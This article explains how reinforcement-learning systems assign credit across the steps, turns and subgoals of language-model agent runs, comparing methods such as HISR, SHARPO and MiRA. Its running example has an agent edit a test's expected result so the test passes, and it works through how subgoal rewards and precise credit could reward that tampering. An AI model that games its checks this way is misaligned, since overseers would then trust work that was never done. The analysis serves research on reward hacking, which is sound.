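Language-model agents often train on the final result alone. In a common method called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each run's score is its result compared with the group's average. Every token the agent wrote in a run gets that run's score. If a shopping agent finds the right product but picks the wrong option, the training system penalises the good search along with the mistake. *TRACE* (2026) says that in tool use, too, a final reward doesn't identify which turns made a correct answer more likely.

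The alternatives differ in what they score.

| Unit | In the login run | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final result | All twelve steps together | Useful and harmful steps get the same credit |
| Step | Each file read, edit or test run | Many steps mean little by themselves |
| Turn | Each response from the model, with any tool calls in it | One piece of work may take several turns |
| Subgoal | For example, steps 4–10, "make the login test pass" | Someone has to choose the subgoals and check them |

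*HISR* compares three of these on simulated household tasks. It uses GPT-4o to group turns by subgoal and trains a model to divide the final score among the groups. Some versions also weight each unit by its importance, which a second model estimates from the whole run.

| What the training system scores | ALFWorld | VirtualHome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final result | 73.9 | 51.0 |
| Each turn | 78.4 | 53.4 |
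| Each subgoal | 80.6 | 55.1 |
| Each turn, weighted by importance | 82.1 | 57.9 |
| Each subgoal, weighted by importance | 83.6 | 59.1 |

In *HISR*, grouping turns into subgoals adds only one or two points. The ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test set of 134 tasks, so the gain there would be two or three tasks. Weighting by importance helps more. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, GPT-4o left 89.3% of the runs ungrouped because each turn already matched a subgoal, so *HISR* scored individual turns in those runs.

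GPT-4o also tended to put repeated attempts at the same subgoal into one segment. This is reasonable for training, but in the login run it would combine the honest repair in steps 4–8 with the changed test in steps 9–10.

*SHARPO* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller segments, such as one passage of reasoning or one action. A copy of the agent reads a successful run of the same task, and the method checks whether this makes the copy more or less likely to produce each segment of another run. Segments that become more likely get more credit, or less blame if the run failed. The success rate on ALFWorld was 84.9%, compared with 70.6% when each run got one score and 78.1% for a related method that weights tokens separately.

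This gain may come mainly from giving short segments more credit, rather than from the comparison with successful runs. At the setting that gave 84.9%, the comparison can change the credit for a segment of average length by at most 1%, while a separate adjustment for length can raise the credit for a short segment by about 15%.

### Changing only the segments

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) report the cleanest test of where to divide a trajectory. They trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool and a calculator. Each tool call has two segments, one in which the model writes the query and one in which it extracts what it needs from the result. The final answer is another segment. They treat each segment as an option.

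At each segment boundary, a second model, the critic, estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. A segment's credit is the change in that estimate over that segment. In one failed run, the agent had to find a film director's birth year. The query segment got +0.28 because the search returned the year, and the extraction segment got −0.22 because the agent left the year out of its notes.

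Kumar and colleagues then varied the segments, repeating the full training three times for each version.

| How the training system gives credit | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Cuts at tool events | 48.0% |
| Cuts at tool events, with query and extraction merged | 46.0% |
| The same number of cuts as in the first row, at line breaks | 43.6% |
| The same number of cuts as in the first row, at random tokens | 42.2% |
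| Cuts at tool events, but credit measured against the final result | 40.9% |

Placing the cuts at random lowered performance by 5.8 points. Some of that loss comes from no longer scoring the query and the extraction separately, but deliberately merging the two lowered performance by only 2 points, so the position of the cuts probably matters too. Keeping the good cuts but scoring each segment against the final result lowered performance even more, by 7.1 points, so good cuts were of little use without a score that measured what happened within each segment.

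*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) varied segment length instead, on school-level maths problems. It placed a boundary after every 2, 5 or 100 tokens at which the model was uncertain. It then had the model finish the answer nine times from each boundary, and scored each segment by how much the success rate changed from its start to its end. Segments of 2 uncertain tokens did slightly better than segments of 5, and segments of 100 did much worse. Since every boundary requires more attempts, the shortest segments were hardly worth the extra computation.

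Both experiments used small models on short tasks, so they don't establish the best segment length for a run of several hundred steps.

### Subgoals for web tasks

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in March, trained agents on longer tasks in simulated websites. Their method, MiRA, works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of subgoals for each task. For "open the first item on my to-do list", these might be to log in, go to the list, review it and open the first item.
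2. A checker marks when each successful run reached each subgoal.
3. The program gives every step a progress label between 0 and 1, rising steadily from one subgoal to the next. With three subgoals, a step halfway between the first and the second gets 0.5.
4. One critic learns to predict this progress. Another learns to predict only whether the whole task will succeed.
5. During training, the agent gets the final reward plus a small reward for each rise in predicted progress. A fall in predicted progress costs it the same amount.

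MiRA's last rule prevents a simple form of cheating. If a robot earned a point every time it picked up a cup, it could earn points forever by putting the cup down and picking it up again. Under this rule, the robot would lose as many points by putting the cup down as it had gained by picking it up, as long as the critic's predictions were consistent.

On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, the open model Gemma 3 12B succeeded 6.4% of the time before any training on these tasks, 30.9% after imitating successful runs, and 43.0% after then training with MiRA. The paper's headline comparison is between 6.4% and 43.0%, which includes the gain from imitation. Without the progress reward, MiRA levelled off at about 35%, so the subgoals account for roughly eight points.

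The way the agents failed also changed. The share of runs in which the agent got stuck fell from about 33% after imitation to 21%, while the share in which it stopped at the wrong place or with the wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues consider this progress because the agents now get further. It could be worse for an overseer, though, because an agent that stops with a wrong answer appears to have succeeded, while a stuck agent has plainly not finished.

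### Meeting every subgoal and failing the task

Wang and colleagues also compared the subgoal checks with the final results. About one in five runs that met every subgoal still failed the task, and about 40% of successful runs had skipped at least one subgoal. A list of subgoals is an incomplete description of a task, so an agent can meet all of them without completing the task. Nothing suggests that the agents were cheating.

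This is why MiRA keeps a separate critic for final success and takes its progress labels only from successful runs. However, this protection depends on how accurate the final check is, and a language model does the checking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model often fails to verify the details of the answer before accepting a run that reached the right page.

Suppose the agent in the login run gets a reward of 0.1 for each of four subgoals (finding the code, editing it, getting the login test to pass and writing a report) and 1 for final success. The table gives the total reward for three ways the run could go.

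| What the agent does | Agent's version of the test used throughout | Original test used for the final check | Original test used for the subgoal too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs the login code | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Changes the expected result, as in step 9 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reports that the test still fails | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the agent can edit the test that scores it, changing the expected result earns the same reward as a real repair. A final check with the original test removes most of that reward, but the agent still gets 0.1 more than it would by honestly reporting failure. GRPO divides each run's score by the spread of scores in its group, so if every attempt fails the final check, a gap of 0.1 counts as much as a gap of 1. Using the original test for the subgoal as well removes the extra 0.1 but doesn't penalise the edit.

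More precise credit makes the problem worse if the final check is wrong. Suppose a critic like Kumar and colleagues' estimates the chance of passing at 30% after the test fails in step 8, and at 95% after the agent changes the expected result in step 9. Step 9 then gets a credit of +0.65, probably the largest in the run. Good credit assignment would therefore single out the tampering for reinforcement, whereas one score for the whole run would reinforce all twelve steps equally.

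The original test can be wrong too. If its expected result really was out of date, it would fail a correct repair. Outside benchmarks, there may be no reliable final check. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) points out that real conversations with agents generally lack a clear pass or fail result. It treats the agent's work on each user request as one segment, but signs of success often come late and could apply to several requests.

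### Cuts that make a run fit in memory

Training systems also divide runs because a model can learn only from text that fits in its context. *KLong* trains an agent to reproduce research papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. Its training examples are runs by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and many are too long to fit, so it splits them into overlapping windows that each start with the task and the paper.

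After this training, the agent's average run grew from 115 turns to 733, and its score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. This was also the stage at which the agent first learned from these long runs, so the gain doesn't show that the cuts were in good places. A later stage of reinforcement learning added another 6.7 points. In that stage, a judge model scored the agent's code against a list of requirements, and the researchers gradually extended the time limit.

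Windows like these would make poor review units because they end wherever the context fills up. Like a fixed monitoring window, one could contain step 9 and the pass that followed but not the failure before it. This could mislead a reviewer, though it does no harm when the model is only learning to predict the next action.
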